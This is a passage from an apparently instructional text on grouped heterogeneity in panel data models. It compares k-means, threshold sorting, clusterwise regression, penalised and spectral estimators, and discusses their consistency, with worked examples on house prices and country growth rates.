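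For the same reason, the method cannot estimate the grouped fixed effects model, in which each group has its own intercept in every period. A separate regression for one unit would have to estimate T intercepts and the slopes from only T observations. The forecaster can drop some regressors or use joint estimation, which does not require a separate regression for each unit.

A different problem is that lagged outcomes bias the estimated slope. In the regression of growth on a constant and last quarter's growth, a shock to this quarter's growth also enters next quarter's regressor, so the regressors are related to earlier noise. A standard approximation of the bias is −(1 + 3ρ)/T, where ρ is the true slope. With T = 25, the expected estimate is about 0.58 for a true slope of 0.7 and about 0.14 for a true slope of 0.2.

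Averaging over the members of a group doesn't remove this bias, since it has the same sign for all of them. The mean estimate for 100 cities with a true slope of 0.7 would still be close to 0.58. The bias also narrows the gap between the two groups from 0.50 to 0.44, which makes them harder to separate. The bias shrinks as T grows, and at T = 60 the expected estimate for a slope of 0.7 is about 0.65.

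Akgün and Okui suggest replacing the individual estimates with bias-corrected or instrumental-variable estimates before running k-means. This is easier in the two-step method than under joint estimation, which doesn't use individual estimates. One common correction, the half-panel jackknife, also estimates the coefficients on each half of the sample. A bias proportional to 1/T is twice as large in half the sample, so subtracting the average of the two half-sample estimates from twice the full-sample estimate removes it. However, the corrected estimates usually have a larger variance, so in a short panel k-means can misclassify more units even though the correction reduces bias.

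### The pseudo-threshold method

Lin and Ng's second method also starts from individual estimates, but sorts them instead of running k-means. With one slope per unit and two groups, it has three steps:

1. Sort the units by their estimated slopes.
2. For each possible cut in this order, run one pooled fixed-effects regression on the units below the cut and another on those above it. Choose the cut with the smallest total squared residuals.
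3. Use the two regressions at the chosen cut as the group coefficients.

The name comes from threshold regression, which splits a sample at an unknown value of an observed variable. It includes "pseudo" because the sorting variable here is estimated rather than observed.

Sorting reduces the number of ways to divide six cities into two groups from 31 to five, one for each place to cut the list. In the worked example, cutting after A, B, C, D or E raises the total squared residuals above those of separate regressions by 9.6, 6.1, 2.8, 4.7 or 8.2, respectively. The best cut is after C, which gives the same groups as k-means. The method checks every cut, so it doesn't depend on starting values. For more than two groups, Lin and Ng suggest splitting each group again in the same way.

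The disadvantage is that each group must contain units that are consecutive in the ordered list of estimates. If noise pushes a unit's estimate far up the list, no cut can return it to its true group without also moving all the units in between. Lin and Ng's k-means method can reassign each unit separately.

Lin and Ng also propose a standardised version for panels with unequal noise. It sorts the units by

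τ̂_i = (b̂_i − b̂_pool) / (σ̂_i Q_i^(−1/2)),

which is proportional to the deviation from the pooled slope in standard errors. In a long panel with two groups, τ̂_i is negative for every unit in the group with the lower slope and positive for every unit in the other, however much their precision differs. A cut at zero would therefore separate the four units from the earlier example that k-means on standardised estimates divided wrongly.

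With several regressors, the coefficient vectors have no natural order. Units can be sorted by the sum of their coefficients, but different groups can have the same sum. In Lin and Ng's example, the two groups have coefficients (0.8, 1) and (1, 0.8), which both add up to 1.8. The difference between the two coefficients separates these groups, but it would not separate groups such as (0.8, 0.8) and (1, 1).

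Lin and Ng choose between the sum and the difference using the signs of each unit's deviations from the pooled estimates. If the two deviations mostly have the same sign, units that are high on one coefficient tend to be high on the other, and the method sorts by the sum. If the signs are mostly opposite, it sorts by the difference. With more than two regressors, the coefficient that varies most is the reference, and every other coefficient gets a plus if it tends to move with the reference and a minus otherwise.

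This rule adds another source of error, because noise can produce the wrong sign. A coefficient that is equal across groups also adds only noise to the sum. In Lin and Ng's simulations with two regressors, their k-means method classified more units correctly than the threshold methods for every panel size, though its coefficient estimates were not always more accurate.

Wang and Su (2021) develop the sorting idea further in *Identifying Latent Group Structures in Nonlinear Panels*. They treat the ordered estimates like a time series with sudden breaks and find the breaks one at a time with an algorithm. To combine several coefficients, they also use the leading eigenvectors of a matrix built from all the estimates. Yu and colleagues object that this method still uses the raw estimates and ignores their precision.

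### Seventy countries grouped by growth rate

Lin and Ng applied their methods to 70 countries from 1965 to 2000, using data from the Penn World Table, a database of national accounts that are comparable across countries. They regressed the logarithm of output per person on a country-specific intercept and a time trend. They then sorted the countries into two groups by their coefficients on the trend, which are their growth rates. They repeated this with first differences, the yearly changes in the logarithm.

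The following results come from Lin and Ng's January 2009 draft. Their published 2012 article also analyses growth across countries, and adds an application to housing markets in US states. The draft gives the growth rates of the two groups as about 0.5% and 2.7% in the text, but 0.61% and 2.51% in the table of estimates. We use the table's figures here.

| Regression and method | Countries, low group | Growth, low group | Countries, high group | Growth, high group |
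|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend, k-means | 30 | 0.61% | 40 | 2.51% |
| Trend, threshold | 30 | 0.61% | 40 | 2.51% |
| Trend, standardised threshold | 28 | 0.61% | 42 | 2.50% |
| Differences, k-means | 45 | 1.13% | 25 | 3.36% |
| Differences, threshold | 38 | 1.26% | 32 | 2.78% |
| Differences, standardised threshold | 37 | 1.26% | 33 | 2.78% |

The k-means method in this table reassigns countries by their squared residuals, but two-step k-means would give the same groups for the trend regression. The simple averages of the individual growth rates are 0.37% in the group of 30 and 2.72% in the group of 40. Their midpoint, 1.55%, falls between Sweden (1.52%), the fastest-growing country in the low group, and Mali (1.59%), the slowest in the high group, so each country is already in the group with the closer mean. The two methods give different group means, however, because Lin and Ng's estimates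 give less weight to countries with noisier data, which brings the two means almost half a percentage point closer together.

Standardising moves only two countries, Cameroon and Ethiopia. Oddly, Ethiopia joins the high-growth group with growth of 0.90% a year, while Sweden, at 1.52%, stays in the low-growth group. Ethiopia's trend is so imprecise that its growth rate is only a few standardised units below the pooled rate. Sweden's trend is more precise, so its growth rate is much further below the pooled rate in those units.

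Lin and Ng use these results to argue against grouping countries by observed traits. New Zealand, Switzerland and Sweden are in the low-growth group, and Ecuador and Syria are in the high-growth group, so grouping by income or OECD membership would not reproduce the division. The argument is weaker for Ecuador and Syria than for the rich countries, because Ecuador and Syria move to the low-growth group when the regression is run in first differences. In that regression, the threshold method reclassifies eight countries and k-means reclassifies fifteen.

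The individual growth rates also show no clear gap at the boundary between the two groups, where Sweden and Mali are only 0.07 percentage points apart. The rates run from −2.4% in Nicaragua to 6.3% in South Korea, and Lin and Ng acknowledge that the high-growth group could be divided further. With two groups, two-step k-means would project South Korea's output per person to grow by 2.7% a year, less than half its own estimated rate.

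## Estimating groups and coefficients together

Two-step k-means makes no further use of the outcomes once it has the individual estimates. Panel clusterwise regression skips those estimates and judges a grouping by how well the group regressions fit the data. It chooses the memberships and group coefficients that minimise

Σ_i Σ_t (y_it − x_it′θ_{g_i})²,

the sum of squared residuals over all units and periods. The algorithm that Akgün and Okui use alternates between two steps, as k-means does:

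1. Start from G coefficient vectors, for example the individual estimates of G random units.
2. Compute each unit's sum of squared residuals under each of the G vectors, and assign the unit to the group with the smallest sum.
3. Run one pooled least-squares regression in each group, θ̂_g = (Σ X_i′X_i)⁻¹ Σ X_i′y_i, summed over the units in group g.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no unit changes group.

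As with ordinary k-means, each run always stops eventually, and the forecaster keeps the best result from many starting points. To group units by their slopes alone, the forecaster first subtracts each unit's averages over time from its outcome and regressors.

For example, suppose a unit's only regressor takes the values 1, −2 and 2 in three periods, and its outcomes are 0.5, −1.0 and 1.6. With the first group's slope of 0.2, the unit's residuals are 0.3, −0.6 and 1.2, and their squares sum to 1.89. With the second group's slope of 0.7, the residuals are −0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, and their squares sum to 0.24. Step 2 therefore puts the unit in the second group.

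### The link to two-step k-means

The two estimators are more alike than their algorithms suggest. We can split a unit's residuals under any coefficient vector θ into two parts:

y_i − X_iθ = (y_i − X_ib̂_i) + X_i(b̂_i − θ).

The first part contains the residuals of the unit's own regression. Least squares makes these orthogonal to every regressor, X_i′(y_i − X_ib̂_i) = 0, so the cross-product of the two parts is zero. Taking the sum of squares of both sides gives

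‖y_i − X_iθ‖² = ‖y_i − X_ib̂_i‖² + (b̂_i − θ)′X_i′X_i(b̂_i − θ).

The first term on the right does not depend on θ or on the unit's group, so minimising the total squared residuals is the same as minimising the weighted distances between the individual estimates and the group means, with weight matrix X_i′X_i. In the three-period example, the unit's own slope is 5.7/9 = 0.633, and the residual sum of squares from its own regression is 0.20. The weighted distances are 9 × (0.633 − 0.2)² = 1.69 and 9 × (0.633 − 0.7)² = 0.04. Adding 0.20 to each gives the same totals as before, 1.89 and 0.24.

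The two algorithms also make the same assignments in every round if they start from the same vectors, because the weighted average of a group's individual estimates equals its pooled regression estimate. In the six-city example, X_i′X_i was 40 for every city, so the joint criterion is a constant plus 40 times the k-means sum of squared distances.

Unweighted k-means and panel clusterwise regression can give different groups when X_i′X_i varies across units. Suppose three units have estimated slopes of 0, 0.5 and 0.9, and their squared regressors sum to 10, 100 and 100. With two groups, unweighted k-means puts the second and third units together because their slopes are closer. Panel clusterwise regression instead groups the first two, which adds only 2.3 to the sum of squared residuals, compared with 8.0 for grouping the second and third. The first unit's regressor varies so little that a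 wrong slope hardly worsens its fit. Grouping the first two units makes sense for forecasting if that regressor continues to vary as little, but the first unit's forecast could be poor if the regressor suddenly changes by more.

Because it compares fitted values, panel clusterwise regression gives the same groups whatever the units of measurement, without any rescaling of the coefficients.

The joint method can be almost as cheap to run as two-step k-means. Akgün and Okui expand the squared residuals as

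‖y_i − X_iθ‖² = ‖y_i‖² − 2θ′X_i′y_i + θ′X_i′X_iθ.

The term ‖y_i‖² is the same for every group, so the algorithm needs only X_i′y_i and X_i′X_i. In the house-price panel, these contain 20 distinct numbers for each area, compared with 300 data points. The forecaster can compute them once and reuse them for every restart.

The equivalence fails when a unit has too few periods, or too little variation in its regressors, to give a unique estimate of its own coefficients. K-means then has no single point to cluster for that unit, but panel clusterwise regression can still compare the unit's squared residuals under each group's coefficients.

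### Searching for the best grouping

There are 4³⁶², or about 10²¹⁸, ways to assign the 362 house-price areas to four groups. Chetverikov and Manresa (2022), in *Spectral and Post-Spectral Estimators for Grouped Panel Data Models*, point out that the k-means problem is NP-hard. Any fast method for this criterion will therefore probably miss the best grouping sometimes.

How often it fails depends mainly on the number of groups. Bonhomme and Manresa tested random restarts on their panel of income and democracy, with 90 countries and seven periods. With two or three groups, 1,000 restarts took less than two seconds and found the same solution as a more thorough search. With ten groups, even a million restarts missed the best grouping:

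| Search with ten groups | Sum of squared residuals | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random starts | 8.035 | 3.4 seconds |
| 1,000,000 random starts | 7.762 | 54 minutes |
| Variable neighbourhood search | 7.749 | 3.8 minutes |

Variable neighbourhood search starts from the best grouping so far, moves a few random units to random groups, and runs the alternating algorithm again. It then tries moving each unit to every other group and keeps any move that lowers the sum of squared residuals. If the result beats the previous best, the search continues from there. Otherwise, it moves more units at random.

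Trying single moves helps because the alternating algorithm holds the group coefficients fixed while it reassigns units. In the earlier rectangle example, k-means stopped with the two bottom points in one group and the two top points in the other, a sum of 36. Moving one bottom point to the top group and recomputing both centres lowers the sum to 26.7. Moving the diagonally opposite top point into the bottom group then gives the best division, with a sum of 4.

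In small problems, an exact algorithm can check whether a search has found the global minimum, so Chetverikov and Manresa overstate their objection that one can never tell. Bonhomme and Manresa adapted such an algorithm to include regressors, and it confirmed their solution for 90 countries in two groups and for 30 countries in three groups. For 90 countries in ten groups, an exact algorithm confirmed only that the grouping was best given the slopes their search had found.

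### Models that need joint estimation

Bonhomme and Manresa estimate the grouped fixed effects model, with common slopes β and an intercept α_gt for each group in each period, by minimising

Σ_i Σ_t (y_it − x_it′β − α_{g_i t})².

The assignment step takes the slopes β as given, computes y_it − x_it′β for each unit in each period, and puts the unit in the group whose path of intercepts is closest to these values. The other step runs one least-squares regression on the whole panel, with a separate dummy variable for each group in each period. Without regressors, the method is ordinary k-means on the units' outcome paths, each treated as a point with T coordinates.

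Each intercept α_gt averages over the members of a group in one period, so its precision depends on group size rather than panel length. This is why the method could work with only seven periods. Bonhomme and Manresa also allow the intercepts to follow known functions of time. This helps with forecasting because a group-specific trend such as α_gt = a_g + d_g t gives an intercept for period T+1, which unrestricted intercepts do not.

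Joint estimation also allows more regressors than periods. With five regressors and four periods, no single unit has enough data for a unique estimate, but a group of ten units has 40 observations for its five coefficients. The assignments may still be poor, because two groups with different coefficients can give a unit the same fitted values in all four periods, and its residuals are then the same for both groups.

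A third use is to allow coefficients to change at different times in different groups. Okui and Wang (2018), in *Heterogeneous structural breaks in panel data models*, give the example of the 1997 Asian financial crisis, which led to restructuring in most Asian economies but left China and India largely unaffected. Pooling affected and unaffected countries makes the average break smaller and harder to detect. Okui and Wang therefore give each group coefficients θ_gt that can change in any period, and minimise

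(1/NT) Σ_i Σ_t (y_it − x_it′θ_{g_i t})² + λ Σ_g Σ_t w_gt ‖θ_gt − θ_g,t−1‖.

The second term penalizes changes from one period to the next, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is a form of the lasso, so it can make some of these changes exactly zero. The periods in which the change is not zero are the estimated break dates. The weight w_gt comes from a preliminary estimate without the penalty. It is large where that estimate barely changes, so the penalty is more likely to set small fluctuations to zero.

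The algorithm alternates between fitting a penalised regression for each group and the usual step of assigning units to groups by their squared residuals. Most of the computing time goes into random starts for the preliminary estimate. With 100 units and 40 periods, 1,000 starts took about 12.5 seconds.

Forecasters can use data from a whole group to estimate the coefficients after the latest break. If a break occurred three quarters ago, one city has only three observations since then, but a group of 30 cities has 90. However, the preliminary estimates come from a separate regression for each period, which cannot include both a constant and a variable with the same value for every unit. This rules out the house-price regression, which includes national price growth. Okui and Wang suggest a different penalty that does not need preliminary estimates.

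Their model lets coefficients change but keeps each unit in the same group. In *Panel Data Models with Time-Varying Latent Group Structures*, the memberships and the number of groups can change too, but only at one break date shared by all units. The procedure first estimates the date, then groups the units separately before and after it.

### Classifier-Lasso

Su and colleagues replace hard assignments with a penalty. Their method, Classifier-Lasso, gives every unit its own coefficients b_i and estimates them together with the G group means by minimising

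(1/NT) Σ_i Σ_t (y_it − x_it′b_i)² + (λ/N) Σ_i ‖b_i − θ_1‖ × ‖b_i − θ_2‖ × … × ‖b_i − θ_G‖.

If the units have their own intercepts, the outcomes and regressors are deviations from each unit's averages. The penalty for unit i is the product of the distances between its coefficients and each group mean, so it is zero when the coefficients equal any one of the means. With group means of 0.2 and 0.7, a slope of 0.45 has a penalty of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, and a slope of 0.2 or 0.7 has none. A sum of distances would pull every unit towards all the groups at once.

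The product has a sharp corner at each group mean, as an absolute value does at zero, so the minimisation can set b_i exactly equal to a group mean instead of only moving it closer. After assigning the units to groups, the forecaster can run a pooled regression in each group, which removes the penalty's direct effect on the coefficients.

The forecaster has to choose G and λ, and Su and colleagues propose an information criterion for both. If the regressors are correlated with the current noise, ordinary panel clusterwise regression would give biased group means, so the method has a version that uses instrumental variables.

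Classifier-Lasso is still prone to local minima. Its penalty is not convex, so the solution is computed by solving a sequence of simpler convex problems. The procedure can also leave some units with coefficients that equal none of the group means. Su and colleagues recommend putting these units in the closest group, as k-means does.

### Pairwise fusion

A different penalty removes the need to specify G. Mehrabani (2022), in *Estimation and Identification of Latent Group Structures in Panel Data*, penalises the differences between every pair of units:

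(1/T) Σ_i Σ_t (y_it − x_it′b_i)² + (λ/N) Σ_{i<j} w_ij ‖b_i − b_j‖.

The outcomes and regressors are again deviations from unit averages. With λ = 0, the solution is the individual estimates. As λ rises, some pairs of units get identical coefficients, and when λ is large enough, all units have the same coefficients. The groups are the sets of units with identical coefficients, so λ determines G. λ is chosen using an information criterion.

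The weights w_ij = 1/‖b̂_i − b̂_j‖^κ come from the individual estimates, and κ is usually 2. They keep the penalty from pulling together units whose estimates are far apart. In the six-city example, the estimated slopes of B and C differ by 0.08, which gives a weight of 156, while those of A and F differ by 0.74, which gives a weight of 1.8. But noise in the individual estimates also affects the weights. A and C belong to the same group and C and D do not, but the estimates in both pairs differ by 0.22, so both pairs have a weight of 21.

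The criterion is convex, so it has a single minimum, which the algorithm can find without random restarts. This is an advantage over k-means and Classifier-Lasso, but the minimum can still put units in the wrong groups if the individual estimates are noisy or λ is badly chosen.

The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of units, and the house-price panel has 65,341. Mehrabani ran into computing problems when the number of units times the number of coefficients exceeded 60,000. That product is only 1,810 for the house-price panel, but it would be 100,000 for a panel of 20,000 firms with five coefficients each.

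The method suits panels with some very small groups, since Mehrabani's theory allows a group to keep a fixed number of members as the panel grows. It is less suitable for very short panels, because the weights require a reasonably precise estimate for each unit.

### Spectral and post-spectral estimation

Chetverikov and Manresa avoid searching over groupings in the grouped fixed effects model. Their method estimates the common slopes before it knows the groups. For a trial slope vector b, it computes the residuals r_it = y_it − x_it′b and builds an N × N matrix with entries

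A_ij = (1/NT) Σ_t (r_it − r_jt)².

Each entry of the matrix is proportional to the average squared gap between two units' residual paths. Because units in a group share their intercepts, the group effects give the matrix a simple pattern that a few large eigenvalues capture. In a large panel, the sum of those eigenvalues is close to twice the variance of the residuals after removing the group patterns. This variance is quadratic in b and smallest at the true slopes.

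A quadratic function is easy to minimise once its coefficients are known, and a few trial values of b are enough to find them. With two regressors, the method needs only six. The minimum gives the spectral estimator. Two more steps lead to the post-spectral estimator:

1. Use the spectral estimate to compute each unit's residual path, remove most of its noise with the G leading eigenvectors of a T × T matrix, and group units whose cleaned paths lie close together.
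2. Run a pooled regression with a separate intercept for each estimated group in each period.

The grouping step splits the units into two random halves and cleans the paths in each half with eigenvectors computed from the other half. This keeps a unit's own noise out of the eigenvectors that clean its path. The step then goes through the units in order. It adds each unit to an existing group if the unit lies within a certain distance of that group's average, and starts a new group otherwise. The distance used is the smallest that gives no more than G groups.

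The easier computation requires an assumption about the regressors that Bonhomme and Manresa's estimator doesn't need. Each regressor must consist of a limited number of group-specific time patterns, which can affect units with different strengths, plus a part that is unrelated to the groups. The spectral step also requires an upper limit on the number of groups times the number of time patterns, and the grouping step requires G itself.

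The slopes are also the same for every unit in this model. Post-spectral estimation is therefore an alternative for panels with group-specific intercepts, but it does not find groups of cities that respond differently to last quarter's growth. A forecaster who wants a spectral method to find such groups can use the one by Yu and colleagues, which starts from individual coefficient estimates.

### Distances between pairs of units

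Mugnier (2022), in *A Simple and Computationally Trivial Estimator for Grouped Fixed Effects Models*, also starts with a preliminary estimate of common slopes, but does not need G or a model for the regressors. The first step can be a convex regression that gives every unit its own intercept in every period, with a penalty that favours a few common patterns. The residuals v̂_it then contain the group intercepts plus noise.

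The distance between units i and j uses every possible third unit k:

d_ij = max over k of |(1/T) Σ_t (v̂_it − v̂_jt)v̂_kt|.

If i and j are in the same group, their intercepts cancel and the difference v̂_it − v̂_jt is only noise. In a long panel, this noise is almost uncorrelated with a third unit, so the distance between i and j is near zero. If i and j are in different groups, the calculation includes third units from both groups. The average product for a third unit from i's group and the one for a third unit from j's group differ by (1/T) Σ_t (α_{g_i t} − α_{g_j t})², so they cannot both be near zero when the groups are well separated.

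The procedure starts a group from the closest pair of units and adds every unit within a threshold distance of that pair. It repeats this with the remaining units until no pair is close enough, and each leftover unit becomes its own group. A final pooled regression estimates the slopes and group intercepts.

Mugnier's default threshold is σ̂ log(T)/√T, where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the first-step residuals. A weakness of this rule is that the threshold is in the outcome's units but the distance is in squared units. Recording growth as 2 instead of 0.02 multiplies the distances by 10,000 but the threshold by only 100, so the same data can give more groups. A forecaster should at least standardise the outcome first, then check how the groups change with the threshold.

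In simulations with 90 units, three groups and no regressors, Mugnier compared the method with k-means on the outcome paths. Mugnier gave k-means the correct number of groups and ran it from 10,000 random starts. The errors are root mean squared errors of the estimated intercepts.

| Periods | Average number of groups found | Error, pairwise distances | Error, k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.5 | 0.154 | 0.096 |
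| 10 | 3.8 | 0.123 | 0.084 |
| 20 | 3.1 | 0.074 | 0.087 |
| 40 | 3.0 | 0.061 | 0.088 |

The pairwise method finds too many groups in short panels but does very well with 20 or more periods. The k-means error should also fall as the panel gets longer, and Mugnier suspects the k-means search missed the global minimum. That would be surprising, since 1,000 starts were enough for three groups in Bonhomme and Manresa's data. The pairwise method does less well with four groups, finding an average of only 3.7 with 90 units and 40 periods.

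The number of operations is proportional to N³T, which is about 2.8 billion for a panel the size of the house-price data. This is manageable, but ten times as many areas would take a thousand times as long. The method also assumes that the noise is uncorrelated across units. House prices in neighbouring cities probably violate this assumption, because a local shock can affect both cities, and its effect would look like a shared group pattern.

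### Using differences in noise variance

All the least-squares methods so far ignore the information about membership in a unit's noise variance. Large firms, for example, tend to have steadier investment growth than small ones. If they also respond differently to the business cycle, the variance of a firm's investment helps to show which group it belongs to. Loyo and Boot (2025), in *Grouped Heterogeneity in Linear Panel Data Models with Heterogeneous Error Variances*, use this information by minimising

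(1/NT) Σ_i Σ_t [σ_{g_i} + (y_it − x_it′θ_{g_i} − α_{g_i t})²/σ_{g_i}],

where σ_g is the standard deviation of the noise in group g. For given memberships, the slopes and intercepts are the usual least-squares estimates, and σ_g² is the average squared residual in the group. The assignment step puts a unit with average squared residual m_g under group g's coefficients in the group with the smallest value of σ_g + m_g/σ_g.

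Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 in group 1 and 1 in group 2. A unit has an average squared residual of 2.8 under group 1's coefficients and 2.5 under group 2's. Ordinary least squares would choose group 2. Loyo and Boot's criterion is 2 + 2.8/2 = 3.4 for group 1 and 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 for group 2, so it chooses group 1. Residuals this large are more typical of the noisier group, and this outweighs the slightly worse fit.

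A normal likelihood would be the more obvious way to include the variances, but it can leave the criterion without a minimum. It replaces the terms in the criterion with log σ_g² and the squared residual divided by σ_g². When groups have their own intercepts in every period, a group with one member fits that member's data perfectly, so its estimated variance is zero and the logarithm goes to minus infinity. Loyo and Boot's criterion avoids this problem because it has no logarithm.

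The gain depends on whether the variances differ between the same groups as the coefficients. In Loyo and Boot's calculations with seven periods, the method misclassified fewer units than least squares when the group variances differed and each unit's variance matched its group's. But a unit from the high-variance group was more likely to be put in the wrong group if its own variance was unusually low. This effect was weaker than under the normal likelihood, and it disappeared when the group means were far apart.

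Loyo and Boot applied the method to firms' spending on research and development. With three groups, spending by the medium-variance firms rose and fell strongly with output. Spending by the low-variance firms, which were mostly large, responded less to output, and spending by the high-variance firms did not follow the cycle. These differences would matter for forecasts. If the groups had differed only in their noise variance, they would have shared the same coefficients, and one pooled regression could have estimated them.

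### Choosing among the methods

For a panel with constant group-specific slopes and enough periods for individual regressions, panel clusterwise regression is a sensible default. It is simple, accounts for how precisely the data determine each coefficient, and is reliable with a few groups and many restarts. Pairwise fusion is worth trying when the number of groups is very uncertain. The main versions of the spectral and pairwise-distance methods group units by their intercepts over time instead of their slopes. All these methods assign each unit to one group, whereas Bayesian grouping can average forecasts over many possible groupings.

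The table compares what each method requires. K is the number of regressors, and "individual estimates" means every unit needs enough data for its own regression.

| Method | Differs by group | G needed in advance? | Other tuning | Computing | Length of panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel clusterwise regression | Slopes, intercepts or both | Yes | None | Many restarts | T can be below K |
| Classifier-Lasso (Su and colleagues) | Slopes | Yes, or from a criterion | Penalty λ | Non-convex | Individual estimates |
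| Pairwise fusion (Mehrabani) | Slopes | No | Penalty λ | Convex, but N(N − 1)/2 pairs | Fairly precise individual estimates |
| Post-spectral (Chetverikov and Manresa) | Intercepts in each period | Yes | Limit on time patterns | Eigenvalues, no restarts | T can be far below N |
| Pairwise distances (Mugnier) | Intercepts in each period | No | Distance threshold | Proportional to N³T | About 20 periods in simulations |
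| Variance-based (Loyo and Boot) | Slopes, intercepts and noise variance | Yes | None | Many restarts or a neighbourhood search | Enough to reveal a unit's noise variance |

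## When the estimated group means are consistent

An estimator is consistent if its error becomes negligible as the sample grows. Since group labels are arbitrary, estimated group means can only be consistent up to relabelling, which means that, for every ε > 0,

P(max_g ‖θ̂_g − θ_g‖ > ε) → 0 as N and T grow,

with the estimated groups numbered in the order that best matches the true ones. The maximum means that all G estimates have to converge. Three accurate means out of four are not enough, because forecasts for the fourth group would stay wrong.

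The estimated group means can converge even if some units are always in the wrong group, because each mean averages over many units and a few misplaced ones barely change it.

### The argument for two-step k-means

Let D = (1/N) Σ_i ‖b̂_i − b_i‖² be the average squared error of the individual estimates. If the forecaster has chosen the correct number of groups, four premises are enough for consistency:

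- **Accuracy on average:** D goes to zero.
- **Separation:** any two true group means are at least c apart.
- **Group size:** every true group contains at least a share p of the units.
- **Global minimum:** no other means and memberships give a smaller k-means sum of squares.

The argument then has four steps.

1. The true means and memberships are one possible solution, and they leave an average squared distance of D. The k-means solution is the global minimum, so it leaves at most D:
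 (1/N) Σ_i ‖b̂_i − θ̂_{ĝ_i}‖² ≤ D.
2. On average, then, a unit's individual estimate is close both to its true coefficients and to the mean of its estimated group. By the triangle inequality, those two must be close to each other:
 (1/N) Σ_i ‖θ̂_{ĝ_i} − θ_{g_i}‖² ≤ 4D.
3. Take any true group g. If every estimated mean were further than r from θ_g, the members of this group alone would push the average in step 2 above pr². Some estimated mean must therefore lie within 2√(D/p) of θ_g.
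4. Once 2√(D/p) is below c/2, no estimated mean can be that close to two true means. Each of the G true means then has its own estimated mean nearby, and none of the G estimated means is left over.

The largest error is therefore at most 2√(D/p), which goes to zero. No step requires any particular unit to be in the right group. Misclassified units add to the average in step 2, so their share must become small, but their number can keep growing with the panel.

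For example, suppose half the cities have a slope of 0.2 and the other half have a slope of 0.7, the noise is normal with variance 1, and the squared regressor averages 1. In a large panel, D is then about 1/T. With 150 periods, the bound is 2√(2/150) = 0.23, which is just below 0.25, half the gap between the slopes, so the argument applies. Each city still has a 0.11% chance of an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint, so a panel of 10,000 cities would have about 11 misclassified. The actual error of the means in this example is far smaller than the bound.

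The noise can be correlated across units, as when neighbouring cities share shocks, as long as each unit's estimate becomes accurate. Lagged outcomes do not prevent consistency either, because the bias they cause is of order 1/T and adds only a term of order 1/T² to D.

Patton and Weller (2019), in *Testing for Unobserved Heterogeneity via k-means Clustering*, prove a similar result for k-means on any estimated parameter, such as a variance or a vector of regression coefficients. They assume that √T times each unit's estimation error is a normal variable plus a remainder that vanishes as T grows, and that the normal parts are independent across units. Their lemma is that

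(1/N) Σ_i ‖θ̂_{ĝ_i} − θ_{g_i}‖² → 0 in probability as N and T grow.

The proof expands the k-means criterion into three parts: the squared gaps between true and assigned means, the squared estimation errors, and the cross-products of the two. The squared estimation errors are the same for every grouping, and the cross-products vanish for all groupings at once if the means are bounded. This leaves the squared gaps, which are smallest when every unit's assigned mean equals its true one. Anyone applying the lemma should check that the remainders are also small on average across units. This does not follow from each remainder vanishing separately, because the number of units grows too.

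The lemma concerns an average over units, so it alone doesn't prevent the estimated mean of a very small group from being badly wrong. Steps 3 and 4 rule this out. Dzemski and Okui (2020), in *Convergence rate of estimators of clustered panel models with misclassification*, work through these steps for groups that differ in their intercepts.

### When a premise fails

A single imprecisely estimated unit can make the average error large. Suppose 99 units have slopes estimated with a standard error of 0.1, and one unit has a standard error of 5 because its regressor hardly varies. The expected value of D is then 0.26, almost all of it due to that unit. If its estimate lands 5 away from the others, putting it in its own group lowers the sum of squares by about 25, while separating the units with slopes of 0.2 from those with slopes of 0.7 lowers it by only about 6. With two groups, k-means therefore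 isolates the noisy unit and puts all the others together.

Small groups are hard to find for a related reason. Suppose 99% of cities have a slope of 0.2 and 1% have a slope of 0.7, with the same noise as before. K-means with two groups can separate the small group, which lowers the average squared distance by about 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025. It can also split the large group into cities with positive and negative estimation errors, which lowers the average by about 0.63/T. This second split is meaningless, but it lowers the average more until the panel has roughly 300 periods. If the small group's share kept shrinking as the panel grew, the number of periods needed to find the group would keep rising.

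When the forecaster specifies too many groups, two estimated means must correspond to the same true mean. Patton and Weller show that the true means, with some repeated, solve the k-means problem in the limit when units differ only in their averages. A surplus group then does little harm in a long panel. But they consider only divisions in which every estimated group contains a minimum share of the units. Standard k-means has no such restriction, so a surplus group can consist of just a few units with extreme estimates.

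A longer panel does not prevent k-means from stopping at a bad local minimum. Suppose three groups of equal size have slopes of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. K-means can assign the two lower groups to one mean at 0.2 and split the highest group between two means very close to 0.9. A unit with a slope of 0.3 is 0.1 from the shared mean and about 0.6 from the other two, so k-means does not reassign it, however precise its estimate.

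The argument uses the global minimum only in step 1, and a solution whose average squared distance is almost as small would also work. The solution with the shared mean is not close enough, because its average squared distance exceeds the minimum by about 0.007 and this excess does not vanish as T grows.

### Joint least squares

Bonhomme and Manresa (2015), in *Supplement to "Grouped Patterns of Heterogeneity in Panel Data"*, prove consistency for panel clusterwise regression with group-specific slopes and a group-specific intercept in each period. The main steps of the proof for a model without those intercepts are as follows.

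Comparing the minimum with the true solution shows that the fitted values under the estimated and true groups become close on average:

(1/NT) Σ_i Σ_t (x_it′(θ_{g_i} − θ̂_{ĝ_i}))² → 0.

The units can be sorted by true group g and estimated group h. The average then equals

Σ_g Σ_h (θ_g − θ̂_h)′M_gh(θ_g − θ̂_h),  where M_gh = (1/NT) Σ X_i′X_i

and the sum in M_gh runs over the units that belong to true group g and estimated group h. The G estimated groups divide up the members of group g, so at least one of them contains 1/G or more of those members. If the regressors of these units vary enough in every direction, a small gap in fitted values implies a small gap in coefficients. Some θ̂_h must therefore be close to θ_g. Separation then matches the estimated means to the true ones, as in step 4.

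The condition on the regressors must hold for every possible grouping, because the grouping is estimated. Bonhomme and Manresa verify it for a single normal regressor that is independent across units and periods and unrelated to the groups. The condition usually still holds when a few units have regressors that barely vary, as long as every group has enough other members.

Joint estimation also handles the noisy unit well in the example of 100 units. With a noise variance of 1, that unit's squared regressors sum to 0.04, compared with 100 for each of the others. Giving that unit its own group lowers the sum of squared residuals by about 1, while separating the two true groups lowers it by about 600. The weights X_i′X_i can therefore affect whether the estimator finds the groups, as well as improve its precision.

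Separation matters only for group-specific parameters. In the grouped fixed effects model, Bonhomme and Manresa show that the common slope estimates converge to the true values even without separation.

### Many units but few periods

Adding units does not make the individual estimates more accurate, so if N grows while T stays fixed, D does not go to zero and the argument for consistency fails.

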